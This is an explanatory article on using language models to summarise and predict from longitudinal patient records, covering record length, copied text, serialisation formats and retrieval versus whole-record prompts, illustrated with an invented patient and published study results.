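# Language models on longitudinal patient records: summarising histories, predicting outcomes, and the risks of joining records into one prompt

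## The patient record and the two tasks

An electronic health record (EHR) is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient in its computer system. A longitudinal record is everything the system stores about one patient across many visits, in chronological order. Hospitals and researchers now give these records to large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, and ask them to summarise the patient's history or predict what will happen next. The simplest method is to join the notes, test results and prescriptions end to end and send them to the model in one prompt. The results then depend heavily on the record, which is usually longer and far more repetitive than an outsider would expect.

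### What a record holds

Part of the record is structured data, meaning coded or numeric entries. A diagnosis has a code; a laboratory value has a number, a unit and a time; a prescription has a drug, a dose and a start date. The rest is free text. Doctors write a history when they admit a patient, a progress note on each day of the stay and a discharge summary at the end. Nurses, therapists and clinic staff also write notes, including two-line accounts of telephone calls. Radiologists report scans in prose too, though some systems file those reports with the test results rather than the notes.

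The patient record grows with each encounter, or contact with care, such as a clinic visit or a hospital stay. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (2025) describes a data set of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York, in which the median patient had 21 visits in ten years and one patient had 2,123. Each encounter requires new documentation, and each author writes a separate document. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) traces this practice to the paper chart, which early software was designed to imitate. As a result, the history of a chronic illness is scattered across hundreds of notes, and there is no single document that doctors keep up to date.

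### Models, prompts and context windows

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. The prompt is all the text sent to the model: in this case, the instructions, the question and the patient's record. The model processes the prompt in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Clinical text needs more tokens per word, probably because abbreviations, drug names and figures break into several pieces. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) measured about 1.7 tokens per word in emergency charts.

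The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. In *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models including Llama 2, which had a window of 4,000 tokens. Patterson and colleagues used the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which could take 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 1 million, the most among the leading models available when Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) ran their analysis for *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*.

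Concatenation means joining many notes and entries end to end into a single text for the model. Kruse and colleagues print a sample that opens with three blood results, adds glucose and lactate "12 minutes later" and an infusion of saline, and then runs straight into a radiology note about a 68-year-old man with a head injury. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test of models on long medical histories, joins all of a patient's hospital admissions in order of time into one input. Working hospital tools do much the same. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a tool built at Stanford that places a patient's record in the model's context window while the doctor waits. The doctor can first choose a time range and the kinds of data to include. If the text still exceeds the window, the software splits it into pieces and processes them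 in parallel.

### How long records are

Patterson and colleagues counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at two Wisconsin emergency departments that share a record system. In 2006, the system's first year, the median chart held 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median chart held 359 notes and 58,662 words, and almost one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has about twenty minutes per patient, including time to read the chart.

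Other counts differ widely, mostly because the researchers studied different patients. Steinkamp and colleagues included every adult with a note at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia over six years, many of whom came only once or twice. Cahoon and colleagues drew 1,000 patients at random from Stanford's hospitals, with notes going back to 1998. The same group later selected sicker patients for a test called BRIE. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses 68 Stanford inpatients who each had at least 100 notes.

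| Count | Patients | Notes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues | All adults, 2015–2020 | 53 (mean) | 4,285 words (median), 16,826 (mean) |
| Patterson and colleagues | All emergency visits, 2022 | 359 (median) | 98,308 tokens (median) |
| Patterson and colleagues | Emergency visits ending in a general ward, 2022 | 541 (median) | 165,193 tokens (median) |
| Cahoon and colleagues, note bloat | Random Stanford sample, 1998–2025 | 436 (mean) | About 466,000 tokens (mean) |
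| Cahoon and colleagues, BRIE | Stanford inpatients with 100 notes or more | 400 (median) | Over 50,000 tokens in 65 of 68 |

The figure of 466,000 tokens is derived from the amount of text that Cahoon and colleagues removed, and a minority of very long records raises it. Even so, a summary would save the most reading on the records that are hardest to fit in a context window. The longest record in BRIE had 9,319 notes.

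Structured data add less. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) found that one coded event becomes a median of 7.41 tokens when a program writes it out as text. The average patient in *Context Clues* (2024), a study of prediction from coded records, had 1,364 events. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of 10,000 tokens per patient.

### How much is repeated

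Steinkamp and colleagues found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words in 104 million clinical notes were duplicates. They counted a passage as duplicate if the same ten words in a row appeared earlier in that note or in a previous note on the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, and it approached 60% in the largest records. Slightly more than half of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier writing, and the rest came from colleagues. Because the method catches only exact repetition, it misses paraphrases, but it also counts some standard wording from shared templates.

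Two other groups found similar figures using different methods. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, compared each of nearly 3 million clinic notes with the same patient's previous note. The median overlap grew from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, while the median note length grew from 401 words to 642. Cahoon and colleagues, in their work on note bloat, used the record system's logs of where pasted and templated text came from. Deleting the template text and all but the first copy of each pasted passage removed 47.3% of all characters, or 220,167 tokens per patient on average. Among the common note types, patient instructions had the most template text and progress notes had the most copied text.

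Codes also repeat. The average record in *Context Clues* had 1,364 events, of which only 237 were distinct. Some of this repetition is legitimate, since a patient with kidney disease needs the same blood test many times, and some comes from diagnoses that staff carry over from one visit to the next.

### Defects in the record

Copy-forward, the reuse of text from an earlier note in a new one, wastes space and can also mislead, because it puts a new date on statements that may no longer be true. Steinkamp and colleagues regard it as a reasonable response to bad software, since copying a fact into the latest note is the main way to keep it where other clinicians will see it. But mistakes are copied too, until there are too many copies for anyone to correct them all.

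Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured copying, and the errors in copied text, in the notes of an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents, the doctors in training who write most of them, rose from 42% to 56%. By 2022, residents typed or dictated only 9% of the text. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against medication records, laboratory values, imaging reports and orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 28% were false statements. For example, one note listed a sedating drug as on hold while the medication record showed nurses still giving it. The remaining 11% were statements that had once been true. One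 note recorded that an oxygen measurement had improved and that doctors were stopping a heart drug, but the measurement had since fallen and they had restarted the drug. Because the study used one reviewer and one unit, the error rate may not carry over to an ordinary clinic, where patients change more slowly, but the same kinds of error very likely occur there.

Copying creates contradictions because the record then contains both the old version and the new one, often under the same date. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observational study of surgical teams, copied notes still listed a patient's feeding tube after it had been removed. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, point out that older notes also vary in reliability, so a program that summarises them has to weigh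 them against each other.

Gaps in a record are harder to notice. A patient may have had years of treatment at a hospital whose notes never reached this system. Patterson and colleagues found that 6.42% of emergency visits in Wisconsin in 2022 and January 2023 began with an empty chart, but they did not count notes from other organisations. A record that does not mention a heart attack is therefore weak evidence that the patient never had one.

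Dates can mislead even when no text has been copied. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in critical care, describes how doctors often see patients in the morning and finish their notes hours later, so text that a program reads at 16:00 may describe the patient's condition at 09:00. This delay hardly matters for a summary of ten years, but it matters a great deal for a forecast about the next few hours.

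Finally, much of the record exists so that the hospital can get paid. A senior surgeon in the acute care study defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had built templates with a separate skin examination because it would otherwise not count towards billing. Diagnosis codes also serve both billing and care. A code may stand for a disease that a doctor confirmed or only for the suspicion that justified a test, and the code alone does not show which. The file also occasionally contains a document that belongs to a different patient.

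### An invented patient

Mrs A is an invented patient, aged 74, whose record contains several of these defects.

- **2019:** Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and prescribe warfarin, a drug that prevents clots.
- **2021:** She bleeds from the gut, and her doctors stop the warfarin.
- **2022:** She starts apixaban, a newer drug with the same purpose. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, is 1.0 mg/dL.
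- **2023:** A radiologist reads a scan as "possible lung cancer". The biopsy is benign, but three later notes copy the words "lung cancer".
- **2026:** Her creatinine has reached 1.9 mg/dL. Today she comes into hospital with breathlessness.

Her record has 400 notes, the median number in BRIE. At about 600 tokens each, they total about 240,000 tokens. That is more text than the median Wisconsin patient over 65 had, and about half the mean in the random Stanford sample. The whole record fits in a context window of 1 million tokens but not in one of 128,000.

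### Looking back and looking forward

A summary of Mrs A's history describes what has already happened. It should state that she takes apixaban and no longer takes warfarin, that the biopsy found no cancer, and that her creatinine has nearly doubled in four years. A doctor can check these statements against the record immediately, but a summary that matches the record can still repeat its errors.

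Unlike a summary, a prediction can't be checked against the record when it is made. Suppose the model gives Mrs A a 20% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of going home. Whether she returns won't show if that figure was right, because some patients with a 20% risk do come back. Researchers need the outcomes of many patients with similar forecasts to judge the figures. To get those outcomes sooner, they cut old records off at a past date, ask the model for a forecast, and compare it with what the hospital already knows happened next. Kruse and colleagues tested models on both tasks. The models wrote discharge summaries and daily assessments from intensive care data, and predicted whether a patient would receive one of six diagnoses, including pancreatic cancer, in the year after leaving hospital.

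The same defect can also do different damage in the two tasks. If the copied "lung cancer" gets into a summary, a careful reader can trace it to its source and delete it. In a forecast of Mrs A's risk of dying within a year, it may raise the estimate without leaving any visible sign.

### The public datasets

Privacy rules keep most records inside the hospitals that made them, so a large part of the published research relies on two public collections. The first, MIMIC, is a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the newest, which combines coded data with free-text notes stripped of identifying details. It covers about 365,000 people who came through the emergency department or intensive care, according to *M3*, a paper on a tool for querying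 it. The second collection, *EHRSHOT* (Wornow and Steinberg, 2023), contains the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks. It also follows patients outside emergency and intensive care, but it contains no notes.

Neither collection has a record like Mrs A's. An average MIMIC-IV patient's discharge summaries total about 8,000 tokens, according to *EHRNoteQA* (2024), a question-answering test based on those summaries. Kruse and colleagues' discharge task used only the last day or two of a stay, an average of 500 to 1,940 tokens. A good score on inputs of that size is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a 240,000-token prompt in which half the text may be old. BRIE's records are much closer to hers, and Cahoon and colleagues are making the notes available to researchers who sign a data agreement. However, all 68 patients come from one health system, and the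 set leaves out laboratory values and prescriptions stored as structured data.

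## Turning a record into text a model can read

The hospital's database stores Mrs A's creatinine results and prescriptions as rows in two tables, separate from her notes. Serialisation converts these rows into text in a fixed format, which a program can then join to the notes. A programmer usually chooses the format once, and the doctors who read the model's output never see it, but it affects how easily the model can find that her creatinine is rising or that her doctors stopped a drug.

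### Collecting, cutting off and sorting

The program first collects the entries filed under Mrs A's patient number; how many of them to send is a separate choice. It then applies a cut-off time, which is the moment of the request for a summary and the prediction time for a forecast on old records. The forecast may use only events from before the prediction time. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, write this rule as t < τ, where t is the time of the event and τ is the patient's prediction time.

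One entry can have more than one time. A nurse may draw blood at 07:50, and the laboratory may release the result at 08:40. The program needs to keep both times. It should sort the result by the time of the draw, because that is when the value described the patient, but it has to use the release time for the cut-off, because a forecast at 08:00 can't use a result released at 08:40.

Events from rows and notes also need to be put on the same timeline. *Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (2026) gives the time of each event in hours from a reference time, with negative numbers for earlier events. The tables supply exact times for repeated measurements, while the notes contain symptoms and reasoning that may be missing from the tables. Dates in notes are often vague, and a program can make them look more exact than they are. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health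 records, tags approximate dates, but human reviewers still found about 600 timing errors in its event lists. In 175 of them, the system had given too exact a date to a demographic fact or to a drug from before the admission.

A period with no entries in the record should stay empty in the text. *Filling the gaps* (Choi, Long and Getzen, 2024) used GPT-4 to write invented doctor's notes for six-month periods in which a patient had no visit, and this improved forecasts of death within a year. In a prompt for a summary, the same notes would add made-up information to the patient's history.

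### Removing duplicates

About half the words in a typical record are repeats, but a program that deletes every repeat will also delete evidence. Suppose Mrs A's creatinine was 1.0 in February 2022 and 1.0 again in April 2023. The second result is a new measurement, which shows that her kidneys were stable for 14 months and that the decline began later. The three notes that repeat "lung cancer" contain no new observation. A doctor may have checked the words before pasting them, but there is no sign of that in the text.

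The rule for removing duplicates has to depend on the type of entry. If two computer systems have sent results from the same blood sample, the program can delete one row. If the result comes from a new sample, the program should keep the row even when the value is identical. If a sentence has been pasted into later notes, the program should keep the earliest copy, with its original date, and add a count of the later ones.

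Repeated prescription entries should be merged rather than deleted. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) used computer-generated patients whose records had one entry per refill, so 25 years of chronic illness could produce hundreds of entries for a handful of drugs. A single line per drug, with start and end dates, preserves nearly everything except missed refills, which can mean the patient stopped taking the drug.

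A cruder rule keeps only the most recent entry for each code. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to fit coded records into 8,192 tokens, or about 32,000 characters. The default list also left out dates. Mrs A's creatinine would appear once, as 1.9, and warfarin and apixaban would both be listed with no sign that she had stopped one of them.

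### Codes, numbers and sources

In the laboratory table, creatinine is recorded as "2160-0", its number in a standard catalogue of tests. Models are poor at working out what such codes mean. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested 20 models on structured records. The highest score for identifying clinical codes in synthetic data was 55, by GPT-4.1, where chance is 50. Looking up the name in a dictionary takes little computation and is exact if the dictionary is complete. Hegselmann and colleagues found 17 coding systems in a sample of 200 patients, and the dictionaries supplied with the data had gaps for six of them. They filled some gaps by hand and dropped two systems, one of which classifies tumours.

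Names can also be too broad. For their simpler statistical models, Gao and colleagues grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories, such as "ischaemic heart diseases". Warfarin and apixaban both count as antithrombotic drugs in this grouping, so it would hide Mrs A's change from one to the other. The official test name "Creatinine [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma" is clumsy, but it distinguishes a blood result from a urine result, and a shorter name needs to do the same.

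Every number needs its unit, and a series needs the same unit throughout. Mrs A's creatinine results might appear as 1.0, 115 and 1.6 if the second came from a laboratory that reports in micromoles per litre and the others were in mg/dL. Converted to mg/dL, the second result is 1.3.

Each item should also be labelled with its date, author and source, so that a model can distinguish a pathologist's report from a line that a resident pasted, and a doctor can find the original. At about 20 tokens per note, these labels would add 8,000 tokens to Mrs A's 400 notes, lengthening them by roughly 3%.

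### Dates and gaps

An absolute date such as 2023-04-20 stays correct if the program moves or deletes the entries around it. Putting the year first also avoids confusion over whether 03/07/2023 is in March or July. But the model has to calculate the intervals between dates itself.

Relative gaps, such as "12 minutes later" in the sample by Kruse and colleagues, make the pace of an emergency obvious. But to date the tenth entry, a reader must add up nine gaps, and if the program deletes one entry without adjusting the next gap, every later time is wrong. Counting back from the cut-off ("four years ago") avoids that problem, but the program must recalculate every figure for each new request. Gao and colleagues give the patient's age, as in "Obstruction of bile duct at 66". That style would put both Mrs A's bleed and the end of her warfarin "at 69" and lose the interval between them.

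Another option is to write the time once, above a group of entries, which saves tokens. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (2026) notes that the model must then infer each event's time from the marker before it. If software splits a long record in the middle of a group, the rest of that group has no date.

Models also have trouble with dates. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) showed that "20250312" can be split into the tokens "202", "503" and "12", which cut across the year, month and day. Heavy splitting was associated with drops in accuracy of up to 10 points on unusual dates, such as those in distant centuries. A follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), found that splitting matters much less in English and other languages with plenty of training text. Errors in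 date arithmetic are a better reason for caution. In the 2025 tests, the best of ten models correctly answered only 65% of questions about adding and subtracting dates. These were mostly small models and current ones are surely better, but ordinary software can calculate an interval without error and print it beside the date.

### How earlier readings enter the prompt

In *Decode Like a Clinician*, Fadlon, Dov and colleagues (2025) compared several of these choices. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, to predict whether a hospital patient would deteriorate. One group consisted of hip-fracture patients treated in Tel Aviv, and the other came from MIMIC-IV. Deterioration included death, a stay of more than 15 days and, for the MIMIC-IV patients, heart failure.

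The researchers changed only how earlier readings appeared in the prompt. One format gave just the latest value of each test, another grouped the readings by test ("Hemoglobin: 13.2, 12.7, 13.0"), and a third grouped them by time, so that readings from the same few hours appeared together. The researchers measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

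| Earlier readings in the prompt | Hip fracture | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value of each test | 75.8 | 84.1 |
| By test, no times | 75.3 | 84.2 |
| By test, hours before the forecast | 76.7 | 84.7 |
| By test, hours since admission | 77.8 | 84.9 |
| By time, no times | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| By time, hours before the forecast | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| By time, hours since admission | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| By time, full date and hour | 77.1 | 88.2 |
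| By time, full date and hour, eight updates | 78.0 | 90.3 |

The prompt contained the last three readings or updates in every row except the first and last. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 76.0 and 84.1 using the latest values, so the language model outperformed it only when it also received the history.

Adding times helped most when the readings were grouped by test. Writing the times as hours since admission worked slightly better than writing them as hours before the forecast in every comparison, though some of the differences are within the variation between training runs. Full dates added almost nothing to the hours since admission, because the researchers set every stay to start on 2 December 2022.

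Grouping by time gave a clear gain only on MIMIC-IV, and nearly all of it came from heart failure, where the best AUC was 87.9, compared with 81.4 for grouping by test. For deaths, the two groupings performed almost equally. Prompts grouped by time also took about 3,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the latest values alone. The experiment tested one small model and used only the first 15 days of a MIMIC-IV stay, so it is weak evidence about how to arrange Mrs A's seven-year record.

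Hegselmann and colleagues found no benefit from including dates. Their model turned each record into a list of numbers for a simple classifier, and adding dates changed the average AUC from 76.9 to 76.5. The text of each record kept only the latest entry for each code, so it contained no trends for the dates to clarify. Keeping the first entry instead cut the AUC to 72.1.

Fadlon and colleagues also tried replacing bare numbers with sentences that interpret them. AUC fell by 0.3 points for the hip-fracture patients and rose by 0.7 on MIMIC-IV. The example printed in their paper describes a blood pH of 7.25 as normal, when the usual range is 7.35 to 7.45. A program that adds such labels can put a clinical error into the record before the model reads it.

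### Sentences, tables and file formats

Pator asked models to list the current drugs of 200 synthetic patients, giving them the same prescriptions in four formats. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.72 out of 1 on JSON, a nested format that computers use to exchange data, and 0.91 on plain sentences. But the sentences came under the heading "Currently active medications", so the program that wrote them had already picked out the current drugs, which was the model's task. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, listed the drugs perfectly for 196 patients from JSON and for 197 from the sentences.

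The larger model did worst on a timeline, scoring 0.87. This is poor evidence against timelines, because most of the names that the strict scoring marked wrong were correct drugs with a code number attached. Pator suggests that the model struggled to reason about time, but each line already showed whether the drug was active.

In other comparisons, no format was best overall. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) found that comma-separated rows suited large commercial models, JSON suited open ones and narrative suited small ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, sentences helped with counting and arithmetic, while a graph-like layout helped with looking up values. Hegselmann and colleagues found that four structured formats all scored within one AUC point of the plain list. Their structured version did help to predict laboratory results (85.9 against 84.2), probably because it included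 the last three values of common tests.

Giving a model a plot of measurements is riskier than giving it the numbers as text. In *HEARTS* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.60 on forecasting blood pressure from text and 0.33 from an image of the same series. Llama 4 Maverick's score dropped much less, so a hospital would have to test the model it intends to use.

### Mrs A's record in two formats

Here are twelve of Mrs A's entries as a database might export them, with a cut-off on 30 November 2026, the day she arrives with breathlessness. DX marks a diagnosis and RX a prescription.

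```
2019-03-12 | DX | I48.91
2019-03-12 | RX | 11289 | 5 mg daily | start
2021-06-03 | DX | K92.2
2021-06-04 | RX | 11289 | stop
2022-02-15 | RX | 1364430 | 5 mg twice daily | start
2022-02-15 | LAB | 2160-0 | 1.0 | mg/dL
2023-04-20 | LAB | 2160-0 | 1.0 | mg/dL
2023-05-09 | NOTE | pathology | Lung biopsy benign
2023-09-14 | NOTE | progress | Hx lung cancer
2024-05-14 | LAB | 2160-0 | 1.3 | mg/dL
2025-06-10 | LAB | 2160-0 | 1.6 | mg/dL
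2026-11-30 | LAB | 2160-0 | 1.9 | mg/dL
```

This takes about 240 tokens. The first format keeps the order and replaces the codes with names:

```
2019-03-12 Atrial fibrillation diagnosed (clinic)
2019-03-12 Warfarin 5 mg daily started (prescription)
2021-06-03 Bleeding from the gut diagnosed (hospital)
2021-06-04 Warfarin stopped (prescription)
2022-02-15 Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started (prescription)
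2022-02-15 Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL (laboratory)
2023-04-20 Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL (laboratory)
2023-05-09 Lung biopsy: benign (pathology report)
2023-09-14 "Hx lung cancer" (resident's note; same words in 2 later notes)
2024-05-14 Creatinine 1.3 mg/dL (laboratory)
2025-06-10 Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL (laboratory)
2026-11-30 Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL (laboratory)
```

The second groups the same entries by subject:

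```
Medicines current on 2026-11-30
  Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, since 2022-02-15
Medicines stopped
  Warfarin 5 mg daily, 2019-03-12 to 2021-06-04
Creatinine, mg/dL (laboratory)
  2022-02-15: 1.0 | 2023-04-20: 1.0 | 2024-05-14: 1.3 | 2025-06-10: 1.6 | 2026-11-30: 1.9
Diagnoses
  Atrial fibrillation, 2019-03-12
  Bleeding from the gut, 2021-06-03
Lung
  2023-05-09 Biopsy: benign (pathology report)
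  2023-09-14 "Hx lung cancer" (resident's note; same words in 2 later notes)
```

The timeline takes about 230 tokens and the grouped version about 220, so the difference hardly matters at this size. It grows with longer series, because each extra creatinine result adds about 20 tokens to the timeline and 13 to the grouped version. These are estimates, and an exact count requires the model's own tokeniser.

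The grouped version puts the five creatinine values on one line, which makes the trend visible. In the timeline of the full record, hundreds of other entries would separate them. The grouped version also lists warfarin under "stopped", where a model is unlikely to mistake it for a current drug. However, the program relies on the prescription table to sort the drugs, so if her doctors had recorded the stop only in a note, it would have listed warfarin as current.

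The timeline shows more clearly why the treatment may have changed, because the bleed and the end of the warfarin are on consecutive lines. The grouped version separates them. A program could put both under a heading such as "Anticoagulation", but it would first have to decide that they belong together, and a mistaken grouping would look like part of the record. With so few structured entries, sending both versions takes about 450 tokens and avoids having to choose between them.

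## Choosing how much of the record to include

Mrs A's structured entries are short enough to send in full. Her 400 notes total about 240,000 tokens, so it is harder to decide how much of them to include. A model with a 1-million-token context window can take them all, but it then has to find a few relevant lines in several hundred pages, and the hospital pays to process those pages again with each new question. The alternatives all involve sending less text, which may leave out a relevant line.

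### Six ways to fill the prompt

Concatenating the whole record into one prompt omits nothing as long as the text fits in the model's context window. The model may still fail to use relevant details in a long prompt, because models tend to use information at the beginning and end better than information in the middle.

Sending only the latest notes means working backwards from the cut-off until the text reaches a set limit. This needs no search, and the notes can still include important old facts because doctors copy them forward. For Mrs A, the last 50,000 tokens would be about 83 notes. If her notes are spread evenly over the years since March 2019, those 83 go back about 19 months, to the spring of 2025. They would leave out the warfarin, the bleed and the biopsy. If one of the copied mentions of "lung cancer" is in those notes, the prompt will contain the false diagnosis without the report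 that disproved it.

Retrieval searches the whole record for passages relevant to the question and sends only those to the model, so its results depend on how well the search finds them.

Extraction requires more processing in advance. A model reads each note once and writes short facts, such as "warfarin stopped on 4 June 2021 after bleeding from the gut", each with its date and source. When someone asks a question, a program searches these facts instead of the notes.

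A running summary also requires a model to read every note in advance, but the model keeps only one text. It summarises the first note, combines that summary with the second note to write a new version, and so on through the record. With a summary of 500 tokens, Mrs A's notes would take about 440,000 tokens of input the first time, and each new note would take about 1,100 after that. Because the model does not reread earlier notes, a detail that it drops in 2021 is lost unless a later note repeats it. A mistake can also pass from one version to the next, much as it does when doctors copy their own notes.

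An agent is a model that can use software tools and decide after each result what to do next. If a doctor asks why Mrs A changed anticoagulants, an agent might list her prescriptions, see that the warfarin ended on 4 June 2021, open the notes from that week and find the bleed. A single search for "apixaban" would probably miss those notes because they date from before she took it. The agent needs several model calls for each question, and it may stop searching too early.

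### How a program ranks passages

A retrieval program first cuts the notes into passages, or chunks. These usually overlap so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one. A small model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training makes the model produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The program embeds the question in the same way and compares the result with every chunk's embedding.

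The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding c, it is

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q · c means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

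Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "Are her kidneys getting worse?" became (3, 4). "Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL" might be (4, 3) and "Lung biopsy: benign" might be (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the creatinine result scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the biopsy scores (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0. The program adds chunks to the prompt from highest score to lowest until it reaches the token limit.

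Dense retrieval searches by meaning, so it can match a question about "kidneys" with a note about "creatinine" even if they share no words. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, ranks chunks of the record by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. It suits exact names, but a search for "apixaban" will miss a note that uses only the brand name, Eliquis.

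Neither method checks whether a passage is true or up to date. If a doctor asks whether Mrs A has lung cancer, the three notes that contain those words may well rank above a pathology report that describes benign tissue. A similarity search returns its best matches even when the record contains no answer.

### A comparison on synthetic histories

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared five ways of choosing which text to include, using the same 1,000 questions. The questions came from *MedLoCoMo*, which has 100 patient timelines averaging about 30 admissions each. A language model created the timelines by rewriting MIMIC-IV records as conversations between a doctor and a patient, so they are not real notes. It also wrote the questions. The history contained an answer to 714 of them. The other 286 rested on a false premise, and the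 correct response was to say that the history did not support an answer.

The four models were Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. They have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and can run on a desktop computer. The whole-history method gave each model as much text as its context window allowed, while the other methods were limited to 7,000 tokens. For the method that used extracted facts, another small model wrote up to ten facts per admission. The hybrid method ranked passages and facts separately, then took them alternately from the two lists. A further model marked the answers.

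The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for all four models and for the three models other than Mistral. The three-model averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Text in the prompt | Answerable, four models | False premise, four models | Answerable, without Mistral | False premise, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 44.8 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
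| Latest admissions | 44.3 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 21.2 |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9 | 28.7 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Extracted facts | 50.2 | 33.5 | 47.7 | 23.9 |
| Hybrid | 63.1 | 30.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |

Across four models, hybrid retrieval beats including the whole history by 18 points on answerable questions, but the gap shrinks to about 4 points without Mistral. Given the whole history, Mistral returned a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted the other 821 as wrong. Its valid answers were right 55.3% of the time, close to its results with the other methods.

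Qwen's result is also doubtful because its window held only 32,000 tokens, so its "whole" history was often incomplete. The average timeline has about 35,000 tokens by the rough estimate that Akinrele and colleagues used, and 74,512 by the count in *MedLoCoMo*. Llama and GLM had windows of 128,000 tokens, enough for most timelines on either count. These two models scored 59.8% on answerable questions with hybrid retrieval and 57.7% with the whole history. All of that gain came from questions about a single admission, where they scored 75.6% with retrieval and 69.8% with the whole history. On questions that needed evidence from several admissions, they scored between 49% and 50% with both methods.

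The gap on false premises depends less on which models are included. It is 11 points without Mistral and about 16 points for Llama and GLM alone. The gap may exist because a long history contains more near matches from which a model can build a plausible answer. Even with hybrid retrieval, the three models other than Mistral accepted about three in four false premises.

With only the latest admissions in the prompt, Qwen scored 83.8% on questions whose evidence was at most two admissions from the end of the history. Its score fell to 36.1% when the evidence was at least 21 admissions back, because this method leaves out older text. Hybrid retrieval scored 61.1% on the questions with this older evidence.

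These conversations contain no pasted notes, so they didn't test how the search chooses between an original statement and its copies. The marking is also uncertain, because a second model's marks matched the first's on only 78.7% of the answers, and no clinicians checked either set of marks.

### Tests on real hospital notes

Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, set three tasks using real notes from a US hospital system. They chose 200 hospital stays for each task, with average lengths of 74,000 to 108,000 tokens. They cut the notes into 128-token chunks and ranked the chunks against a fixed query, such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" They then compared the top 60 chunks with the same amount of text from the latest notes, and with up to 128,000 tokens of notes.

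The scores below are F1 scores for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. F1 combines the share of correct items that the model found with the share of its listed items that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | 60 retrieved chunks | Latest 8,000 tokens | Latest 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the scans, with dates | 73.5 | 22.2 | 77.0 |
| Name the antibiotics | 80.1 | 67.1 | 77.5 |
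| Name the main diagnoses | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.3 |

The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, followed a similar pattern. On scans, retrieval came within four points of the long prompt for all three models while using a small fraction of the text. On antibiotic names, retrieval did slightly better than the long prompt.

The tasks differ in where the evidence appears in the record. A patient may have scans on any day of a stay, so the last few notes mention only some of them. Doctors tend to repeat the main diagnoses in every note, which probably explains why the latest 8,000 tokens were enough for the diagnosis task. The low scores on diagnoses may also reflect disagreement about which ones count as "main".

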